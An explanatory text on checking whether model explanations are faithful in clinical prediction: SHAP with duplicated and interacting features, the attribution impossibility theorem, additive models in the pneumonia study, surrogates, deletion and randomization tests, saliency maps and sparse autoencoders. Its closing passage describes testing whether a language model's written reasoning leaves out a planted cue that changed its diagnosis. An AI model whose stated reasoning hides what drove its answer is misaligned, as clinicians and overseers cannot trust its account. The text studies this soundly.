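The data do not show which pair is right, so the choice depends on the fitting procedure. Ridge regression, a common procedure, penalizes the sum of the squared weights and would produce 0.25 and 0.25. The lasso, another procedure, penalizes the sum of their absolute values. It would rule out 1.5 and −1.0 but penalizes the other two pairs equally.

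The weights 1.5 and −1.0 correspond to odds ratios of 4.5 for age on the admission form and 0.37 for age on the anaesthetist's chart. The second ratio makes older age look protective. Real records rarely contain exact duplicates, but they often contain closely related laboratory tests, whose weights can take opposite signs in the same way.

The misleading weights still have perfect descriptive accuracy, and the three models would give different predictions if a patient's two age entries ever disagreed. If the admission form correctly placed a patient in the oldest band but the anaesthetist entered the youngest, age would add 1.0 to the log odds in the model with weights 0.5 and 0. It would add 0.5 in the model with equal weights and 3.0 in the model with weights 1.5 and −1.0.

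### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values handle duplicates in one of two ways, depending on whether the software fills in unrevealed features from the whole population or only from matching patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first kind of value interventional and the second observational. For a patient in the oldest age band, the three models get these attributions for the two copies of age:

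| Weights of the two copies | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | +0.5 and 0 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | +0.25 and +0.25 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
| 1.5 and −1.0 | +1.5 and −1.0 | +0.25 and +0.25 |

Chen and colleagues describe interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value for that feature and the average, even when features are correlated, so interventional values reproduce any oddity in the weights. Observational values split the credit equally between the two copies of age because both carry the same information about the patient, so no one can tell from them which of the three models the hospital is using.

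Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The interventional value for BMI was zero, but the observational value was not, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. Crediting BMI also reduced the importance assigned to the other features. This credit misdescribes the model's formula, but it could help an auditor discover that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature its developer deliberately excluded, such as race.

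The researchers argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and that most explanations should be true to the model. In one test, they used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages one by one. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This test strongly favours interventional values, since in a linear model they measure exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. For biological discovery, where researchers care more about nature than about a particular model, observational values recovered more of the truly relevant features from a model with few nonzero weights.

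According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Shapley values are the only attributions with certain desirable properties, but this uniqueness holds only after someone has fixed the value function, the v(T) in the Shapley formula. Developers sometimes cite the uniqueness to defend SHAP, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that the many ways of applying Shapley values to a model give different outputs. The most widely used packages draw from the whole population, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), so most published SHAP charts are probably interventional.

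*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to the trained model, be stable under retraining and order every pair of features. If one training run gives the two copies of age weights of 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.5, faithful rankings of the two models must contradict each other. The preprint recommends averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the one model the hospital uses.

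### How attributions lose interactions

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose half of all patients take drug 1 and half take drug 2, independently. Let x₁ be 1 for patients who take drug 1 and 0 for the rest, and define x₂ the same way for drug 2. One model calculates the log odds of a complication as 4·x₁·x₂, so only the combination of drugs matters. Another calculates them as −2 + 3·x₁ + 3·x₂, so each drug adds 3 to the log odds whether or not the patient takes the other.

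| Drugs taken | 4·x₁·x₂ | −2 + 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| One only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | −2 |
| Average over all patients | 1 | 1 |

For a patient who takes both drugs, the two models have the same output, baseline and attributions. In the additive model, revealing either drug always adds 1.5. In the model with the product, revealing one drug raises the expected output from 1 to 2, and revealing the other then raises it from 2 to 4. Averaging over the two orders gives each drug 1.5 again.

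The patient's doctor may want to know how the prediction would change if the patient stopped one of the drugs. Both models predict a risk of 98% with both drugs. Stopping one would lower the predicted risk to 50% in the product model and 73% in the additive model. Stopping the other as well would not change the prediction further in the product model but would lower it to 12% in the additive model. The doctor could not work out any of this from a chart that shows +1.5 for each drug.

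An analyst could tell the two models apart by plotting the attributions of many patients, because a patient who takes only drug 1 gets +0.5 for it in the product model and +1.5 in the additive model. A ranking would still not distinguish the models, because the drugs tie in both.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2024). A person who sees the attributions for one case may want to infer how the model's output would respond if a certain feature changed. For a broad class of models and attribution methods, that person cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

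The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and for the baseline. For Shapley values, this property is called efficiency. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline case to the patient's case.

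The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and the data:

- The feature is continuous, or at least takes many values, and the baseline includes values outside the small range around the patient that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way within that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

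Suppose the person wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with blood pressure near the patient's current value. Any rule for deciding from the attributions has a specificity (the probability of answering "rises" when the output rises) and a sensitivity (the probability of answering "falls" when it falls). Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each over all the models in the class, and prove that

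specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the patient's output minus the average output. Suppose a model's output is 2 at the patient's blood pressure and rises with pressure around that point. Redrawing the curve only at blood pressures far from the patient's can make the average output 1 or 3, and so the attribution +1 or −1, without changing the model's behaviour near the patient. The same is possible for a model whose output falls around that point, so an attribution of +1 does not show whether the output rises or falls with pressure near the patient.

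A positive attribution therefore does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, nor does an attribution of zero necessarily mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is not valid in general.

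A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. The researchers trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none made up of patient records, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

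Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the values divide up the difference from a baseline and were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Chen and colleagues had argued similarly that each version is meaningful in its proper context. Their loan example does not conflict with the theorem, because they used a linear model and moved each feature to its average. The defence is sound, but predicting the effect of a change is what matters most in a clinic, where a doctor may well read a SHAP chart as a guide to what to change.

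Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by changing the feature and recalculating the model's output. The theorem does not formally apply to the two drug models, because their features are yes-or-no, but a single recalculation without one of the drugs is enough to tell them apart. Continuous features can require many more evaluations. In one of the paper's examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000.

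### Generalized additive models and the pneumonia study

Developers can also avoid the problem by using a model whose structure they can display in full. The best-known medical example began in the mid-1990s, when a large US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

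Another team on the project was building readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of them stated that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions could have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

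The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalized additive model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and described each with 46 features from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its basic form is

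log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x₄₆ are the features, and each f is a function that the program learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built the functions from many small decision trees, so they can bend and jump. A graph of each function shows how much the feature contributes to the log odds at each value. The term for age, for example, rises from about −0.25 below 50 to about +0.35 above 85, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.8.

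The researchers then added ten terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which covers a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, risk was highest for the youngest, while among those without cancer it rose with age. A ranking would score age and cancer separately, so it would not show this reversal.

The models were at least as accurate as the black boxes in the comparison. Their AUC was 0.854 without the pair terms and 0.858 with them, compared with 0.846 for random forests, 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

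The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients who had the condition. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 AAAS meeting, explains that researchers in the 1990s missed the pattern for chest pain because the rule-based system had not learned a rule about it.

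An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it leaves the average log odds unchanged, because the researchers had shifted every term to average zero over the training patients. Deleting it without retraining also prevents related features, such as wheezing, from taking on its effect. Redrawing it is harder to justify precisely, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without the extra care, so the expert has to choose the new value by judgement.

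Either edit could make the model look slightly less accurate on the test data, since the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, observes that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

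### What a ranking would have shown

Caruana and colleagues do not give an importance rank for asthma, but no rank would have exposed the problem. A high rank would probably have reassured doctors, since a lung disease ought to matter in pneumonia, and few people would have looked at a feature near the bottom. Most importance scores for a whole dataset have no sign. In the infection model, changing the weight for steroids from 2.0 to −2.0 would make steroids lower the predicted risk instead of raising it, but the mean absolute attributions would stay the same.

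Signed attributions for individual patients would have been more useful than a ranking. A SHAP chart for a patient with asthma would probably have shown asthma lowering the risk, and an alert doctor might have questioned it. But someone would have had to look at such a chart and realize that this negative score meant something different from the −0.2 for a patient without diabetes in the infection model. Even then, if the model were a neural network, the developers would have had no single term to edit.

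Caruana and colleagues use importance scores to decide which graphs to show first when a model has too many to inspect. They suggest scoring each term by the loss in AUC when it is removed, its predictive power on its own, or the largest contribution it makes for any patient, and note that "no one measure is correct or best". The ranking helps experts find the relevant graphs, and the graphs describe the model.

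### Curves that expose imputed values

Clinical records have many gaps, and developers usually fill them before training a model, a step called imputation. The curves of an additive model can reveal where this has gone wrong. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that the heart rate curve of a model trained on the pneumonia data added 0.22 to the log odds of patients with rates between 38 and 125, which includes the normal range. The dataset contained no patients with recorded rates in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, presumably because it was normal, and the dataset listed it as zero, which previous users of the data had not noticed.

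The model's predictions are reasonable as long as future records follow the same convention. But if a hospital started entering normal heart rates, the model would overestimate the risk of healthy patients. An expert can fix this by lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to the value the model learned for zero.

Editing cannot fix every such problem. In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this test when a patient's oxygen level seems good. The dataset's creators had filled the gaps with the average of the measured values, about 323, which is well below the healthy level of around 1,000. The model therefore learned a sharp dip in risk at 323, and patients with a true ratio of 323, whose lungs are impaired, get the same low score as the untested healthy patients.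 No edit can separate two groups that share the same value, so the developer has to give missing values a separate code and retrain the model.

Chen, Tan and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for such spikes, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the intensive care data. More sophisticated imputation can be harder to detect. Two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other features gave many of the untested patients P/F ratios far below 1,000. This lowered the predicted risk for truly sick patients across a wide range of ratios instead of producing one obvious spike.

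### Equally accurate models with different curves

Whether a curve reveals such a fault depends on the algorithm used to fit it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several algorithms for training generalized additive models on ten datasets. The most accurate algorithms performed about equally well but often learned different curves. On the intensive care data, a model built from decision trees captured the dip in the P/F ratio. A model built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not represent the sudden drop, and its distorted curve underestimated the risk for ratios from 300 to 600.

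This disagreement can affect people's conclusions. On data about criminal defendants, one additive model showed almost no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect. The first model came from an algorithm that concentrates on a few strong features, so it may have got the information about race from features correlated with it. The duplicated age entries caused the same problem. Each graph accurately describes its own model, but a reader who saw only one could misunderstand the data.

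*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that variable importance from an inaccurate model need not reflect the process that produced the data. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that good accuracy is not enough either. They recommend tree-based additive models, which captured anomalies best in their tests, although one of them, Caruana, helped develop that kind of model. To check whether a surprising curve reflects the patients or the algorithm, a developer can fit a second additive model with a different algorithm and see whether the same shape appears.

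## Descriptive accuracy in complex models: testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A developer can draw every curve of a generalized additive model, but a neural network has no such curves to draw. Publishing the network's weights, as in the checklist example that Loftus and colleagues give, would not help readers much. A small change to the infection model shows why. Put two intermediate values between the features and the output:

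h₁ = S + D

h₂ = S − D

log odds of infection = −3 + 0.5A + 1.4h₁ + 0.6h₂

This version gives every patient the same prediction as the original formula. Steroids still add 2.0 to the log odds (1.4 + 0.6), and diabetes still adds 0.8 (1.4 − 0.6), but neither number appears in the list of weights. A reader can work them out here in a minute, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of weights and a nonlinear step in every layer.

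A complex model needs a separate, readable explanation, and analysts have to test that explanation against the model. They can compare the explanation's predictions with the model's, remove the features it lists, scramble the model's weights, or try the explanation method on a model whose workings they already know.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate is a simple model that reproduces the outputs of a complex one. To build one, an analyst runs the complex model on many patients and fits a short decision tree or a linear formula to the model's outputs instead of the patients' actual outcomes. The analyst then counts how often the two models agree on new patients. LIME works the same way but covers only cases similar to one patient's.

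Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk of infection is at least 20%. The infection model then flags everyone who takes steroids. It also flags patients in the oldest age band who have diabetes, because their predicted risk is 23.1% even without steroids. A surrogate with the single rule "flag patients who take steroids" agrees with the model for 91.8% of patients. But the model flags only about one patient in ten, so a rule that flagged nobody would agree for 89.8%. The steroid rule misses four-fifths of the patients the model flags, and everyone it misses is an older person with diabetes. Overall agreement doesn't show this, so analysts should also report agreement among flagged patients and within clinically important groups.

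A surrogate can agree perfectly with the model without using the same features. The rule "flag patients who take steroids, and patients in the oldest band who have diabetes" reproduces every flag. Suppose again that every patient on steroids takes a stomach-protecting drug and nobody else does. A rule that uses the drug instead of steroids would also reproduce every flag, although the model gives the drug a weight of zero.

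Rudin describes a real dispute over whether an explanation was true of a model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. If so, the linear model could predict COMPAS scores fairly well and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

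### Removing features or keeping only a few

An analyst can test a list of important features by changing them and running the model again. *Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two versions of this test. In single deletion, the analyst removes one feature at a time, and removing the top-ranked feature should change the output most. In incremental deletion, the analyst removes features cumulatively, in order of importance or in reverse, and tracks the output.

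*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) gives formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text classifiers. For an input x and an explanation's k most important parts, comprehensiveness is 1 if removing those parts changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is 1 if the model gives the same answer from those parts alone, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues average both scores over different values of k and over all inputs, and compare them with the scores for randomly chosen parts.

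Both scores can be calculated for the patient in the oldest age band who takes steroids and has no diabetes, with features removed by setting them to 0. Removing steroids lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 11.9%, and the patient is no longer flagged, so comprehensiveness is 1. Keeping only steroids gives a risk of 26.9%, and the patient is still flagged, so sufficiency is also 1. An explanation that ranked age first would score 0 on both, because the patient is still flagged without age (26.9%) and is not flagged with age alone (11.9%).

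If the same patient also has diabetes, the predicted risk rises to 69%. Removing steroids lowers it to 23.1%, removing diabetes to 50%, and removing age to 45%. The patient stays flagged each time, so every explanation scores 0 for comprehensiveness at k = 1, even though the model uses all three features. Measuring the change in predicted risk instead of the flag would show the effect of steroids immediately, and incremental deletion would show it at the second step.

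Images raise another problem because the analyst has to replace the removed part with something. A black square over the lower left lung produces an X-ray unlike any in the training data, and the output may change because of the square rather than the missing lung tissue. The FDA researchers acknowledge that accuracy can fall after such a change for several reasons. They used synthetic mammograms, which let them generate the same breast with and without a lesion.

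The two scores can also favour different explanations. Sun and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on two language models, using two tasks: deciding whether one statement follows from another, and fact checking. Explanations that rated single words did better on comprehensiveness, while explanations that linked phrases from two parts of the text did better on sufficiency. Neither task was medical, but the developer of a clinical model could report only the more flattering score.

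### Randomizing the weights

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, it should change when an analyst erases that learning by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. The analyst then produces the explanation again and compares it with the original. An explanation that barely changes probably depends on something else, such as the outlines in the input image.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied this test to eight methods for making saliency maps, heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. They used networks that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a dataset of 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia in another of 14,863. They randomized the networks' layers one at a time, starting at the output, until no trained weights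 were left.

They compared the maps using an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if its maps from the trained and the fully randomized network were less alike, on average, than its maps of two different X-rays. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax data and two on the pneumonia data. Three methods passed on both, including Grad-CAM, a widely used method that highlights the regions where a late layer contributes most to the output. XRAI failed on both. It divides an image into regions before scoring them, so the shapes in its maps come partly from the X-ray itself, which may explain why they remained after the network was randomized.

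The pass mark depends on the method. If a method produces similar maps for different patients' X-rays, it can pass even when its maps change only slightly after randomization. More importantly, an explanation can depend on the weights and still be false. For example, software could report every weight of the infection model with its sign reversed, giving steroids −2.0 and diabetes −0.8. The software would pass easily because its report would change whenever the weights changed.

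Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, describe a test with human participants. Eleven people saw explanations from two networks, one accurate and one much less accurate because the researchers had randomized some of its weights, and had to say which network was more accurate. For photographs of everyday objects, participants beat chance only with the researchers' own method, which groups neighbouring parts of an image into a hierarchy, and not with integrated gradients or a method that covers parts of the image. This test is harder to pass than one that only checks whether the explanation changes, because people must also be able to learn something about the model from the change.

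### Building in a known answer

The tests so far examine a model that nobody fully understands, but researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they know. In a white box check, they explain a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree. In a simulation study, as Singh and colleagues describe it, they define a simple process, use it to generate a large amount of data and train a complex model on that data. If the model predicts new cases almost perfectly, it has presumably learned the process, so explanations of the model should match that process.

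Researchers can test heatmaps for an image model by training the model on data with a planted shortcut. For example, they could print a small letter in the corner of nearly all the X-rays that show pneumonia and hardly any of the others. If the trained network's accuracy falls sharply when they remove the letter, the network relies on it, and a faithful heatmap should highlight that corner. Without this accuracy check, a heatmap that ignored the corner might be correct, because the network might have learned to recognize pneumonia itself.

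Some shortcuts arise by accident. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, a paper on psychiatric diagnosis, describes a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network performed very well at first but much worse at other hospitals. According to the paper, it had learned to recognize traces of a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk.

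A method that finds a planted letter might still miss this kind of shortcut. The letter occupies one corner, whereas a machine can affect the brightness or grain of the whole image, which a heatmap cannot show well. Similarly, a method's success on a small decision tree is weak evidence that it will work on a large network. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) therefore calls for realistic synthetic tests and for developers to try interpretation methods on at least dozens of different tasks, as researchers have long done with prediction methods.

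When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers sometimes measure a substitute. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, split descriptive accuracy into stability and "trueness", the probability that a method ranks the features correctly. Nobody knew the correct rankings for their 25 real datasets, so they retrained each model on 200 random resamples and recorded how often the most common top-three list appeared. This frequency is an upper limit on trueness because the correct list cannot appear more often than the most common one. In their tests, simple models gave the best rankings on datasets that could be predicted accurately, and SHAP with boosted trees did best where accuracy was low.

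An upper limit can rule out a method whose rankings keep changing, but it cannot show that a ranking is right. Software that listed the features alphabetically would get a perfect score because it would produce the same list every time.

### Plausible maps and flawed classifiers

*Evaluating Explainability* gives a clear example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this background would describe the classifier correctly, even though it would poorly match a radiologist's outline of the tumour. If the heatmap highlighted the tumour instead, it would match the outline much better but hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

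The FDA researchers nevertheless recommend testing explanations in a fixed order: consistency under small changes to the image, then plausibility, fidelity, and usefulness to clinicians. They want to save experts' time by filtering out poor explanations early. But developers who filtered by plausibility would discard the background heatmap, which was evidence that the classifier was flawed, before testing its fidelity. It would be safer to measure fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a warning about the model.

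Most evaluations of saliency maps in medicine have measured plausibility, by checking whether the maps highlight the abnormality. Arun and colleagues did this and also randomized the model's weights. To measure plausibility, they treated each pixel in a map as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the abnormality, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the abnormality, and recall is the share of the abnormality that the map highlights.

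| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average location in earlier X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is one map of where the abnormality usually appears, used for every patient. Only XRAI was significantly better than this map on either dataset. On the pneumonia data, two methods located the disease better when applied to an untrained network than to the trained one.

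XRAI located the abnormality best but failed the randomization test on both datasets. A hospital that chose its method by asking radiologists which maps looked right might well have picked XRAI. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation, another of the eight methods, highly. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test but located pneumothorax no better than the fixed map did.

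Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well humans agree. The researchers measured overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that either covers, and hit rate, the share of cases in which the saliency map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower.

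The results varied by finding. Overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either Grad-CAM highlighted regions the network had not relied on, or the network had recognized these patients by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate faults in the model from faults in the saliency method. Deleting the device from the image and running the network again would help to identify the cause.

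Saliency maps appear to be even worse at locating lesions in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a standard network, 50 from each of three datasets. Of these, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. This study also tested whether the maps located the lesion, not whether they were faithful to the model.

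Even if a saliency map correctly marks the part of the image a network uses, it does not show how the network uses it. Rudin shows a photograph for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem. Radiologists could check for it by comparing the maps for several diagnoses. If the maps for pneumonia and heart failure highlight the same area, they do not explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

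*Evaluating Explainability* (2026) tested plausibility and fidelity separately. FDA researchers trained a network to find lesions in synthetic mammograms and examined two heatmap methods on 150 images, half of which contained a lesion. Eigen CAM displays the main pattern in the network's intermediate values, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and records the effect on the output. Ablation CAM's maps matched the true lesion locations much better. Covering the area it highlighted also reduced the network's accuracy, while covering the area Eigen CAM highlighted did not. Ablation CAM may have done better on this covering test partly because both the method and the test remove something and observe the result.

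The study also shows that such results are hard to interpret. In one example, the researchers covered the most highlighted area and the prediction stayed the same, but the heatmap changed substantially. They count this as a sign of higher fidelity. By the logic of deletion, however, it is evidence against the original heatmap, because the prediction did not depend on the area highlighted most. The paper sets no threshold for any of its measures, so developers have to justify their own.

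### Looking inside the network

Heatmaps and feature scores relate a network's inputs to its output. Other methods analyse the network's intermediate values to try to describe the steps in between. Contextual decomposition, which Singh and colleagues review, follows a chosen group of features through the network. At every layer, it splits each intermediate value into β, the part credited to the group, and γ, the part credited to everything else, so that β + γ equals the original value. It can therefore score combinations of features, such as the phrase "not very good" in a film review, where "not" reverses the effect of "very good".

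The split depends on a convention. For a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, the method sets the new β to the output that the group's part would produce alone, and the new γ to the remainder. Suppose the group contributes +2 to a unit's sum and everything else contributes −3. The sum is −1, so the unit's output is 0. The method credits the group with +2 and everything else with −2. But without the group the sum would be −3 and the output would still be 0, so the group made no difference at this unit. The parts always add up to the unit's output, but that does not prove that the method has assigned credit correctly.

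As evidence for the method, Singh and colleagues report that the phrases it scored as most positive and most negative, such as "great fun" and "bleak and desperate", really were positive and negative. This checks whether the scores are plausible. If the network had learned something odd about film reviews, even a perfect description of it would have failed the check.

Sparse autoencoders are a newer tool, which researchers have used on language models and on models of medical images. A single intermediate value in a network often responds to several unrelated things, as h₁ in the rewritten infection model responds to both steroids and diabetes. The autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small second network that translates the list of intermediate values, h, into a longer list, z, and then back into an approximation of h:

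z = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimize |h − ĥ|² + λΣz. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes having many active entries in z at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the rewritten infection model, a patient who takes steroids and has no diabetes has (h₁, h₂) = (1, 1), and a patient with diabetes who takes no steroids has (1, −1). Only 0.5% of patients have both, so the sparsest code for this population has one entry that is active for steroids and another for diabetes. The steroid entry adds 2.0 to the log odds and the diabetes entry adds 0.8, so the autoencoder recovers numbers that were not apparent from the list of weights.

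Real networks have no original formula to compare the result with, so it must be tested in other ways. An analyst can replace h with the reconstruction ĥ in the network and check whether the predictions change. If they do, the code has left out something that the network uses. The analyst can also set one entry of z to zero. For the patient in the oldest age band who takes steroids, setting the steroid entry to zero lowers the log odds from 0 to −2, which shows that the model relies on that entry.

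Measuring an entry accurately does not show what it means. People usually name an entry after looking at the cases in which it is most active, but the name is only a plausible guess until it is tested, because other names may fit the same cases. If every patient on steroids also takes a stomach-protecting drug, "steroids" and "stomach drug" fit equally well. An entry that is active for X-rays with a pacemaker might be responding to the portable machines that hospitals use for their sickest patients. To test a name, the analyst has to change the input, for example by giving the model an artificial record with the stomach drug but no steroids, and see whether the entry is still active.

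### Written explanations

Radiologists explain their findings in words, so several groups have built systems that write explanations for an image classifier. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, argue that the usual way of training these systems produces text that is plausible but not faithful to the classifier. The developer trains a text generator to imitate human-written explanations. In MIMIC-NLE, the main dataset for chest X-rays, these come from radiologists' reports. The reports describe what a radiologist saw, so they would be the same whichever classifier the hospital used. They are least useful when the classifier is wrong, since a radiologist's correct account cannot explain a mistaken prediction.

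Rio-Torto and colleagues try to make written explanations reflect how the classifier reaches its diagnoses. Their system writes an explanation for each diagnosis, and another network turns that explanation into an artificial X-ray, which the classifier then processes. Training rewards the system if the classifier's intermediate values for the artificial images are close, on average, to those for the real image, and if each artificial image leads to the original diagnosis. A separate part of the training keeps the wording similar to clinicians' explanations and needs as few as five examples per diagnosis. The researchers report that the resulting explanations are faithful and plausible.

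This is a form of the sufficiency test, which measures whether the explanation alone is enough to reproduce the classifier's response. It could still miss a shortcut. Suppose the classifier recognizes pneumonia by traces that the intensive care unit's X-ray machine leaves in its images. An image generator trained on the same hospital's X-rays may add those traces whenever the text mentions pneumonia. The classifier would then respond as before, and the explanation would get a good score even though it mentions only a cloudy area in the lung.

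The dataset also limits what agreement with radiologists can show. About 77% of the dataset's explanations cite lung opacity, the general term for such cloudy areas, as evidence. A system that always cited opacity would therefore often match the radiologists, regardless of what the classifier did.

A general language model differs from these systems because the same network writes both the explanation and the answer. It can write several paragraphs of reasoning about a patient before it names a diagnosis. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can influence the diagnosis, but it is not guaranteed to include every factor that influenced the diagnosis.

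Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by planting a cue. They give the model a set of case descriptions, then give it the same cases with an added remark, such as that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia. Among the cases where the remark changed the answer to pneumonia, they count how often the reasoning mentions the remark. If the remark changed 30 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 12, the reasoning left out a decisive influence in 60% of those cases. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the researchers have to run each case several times to be sure that the remark caused the change. The test covers only the influence they planted.

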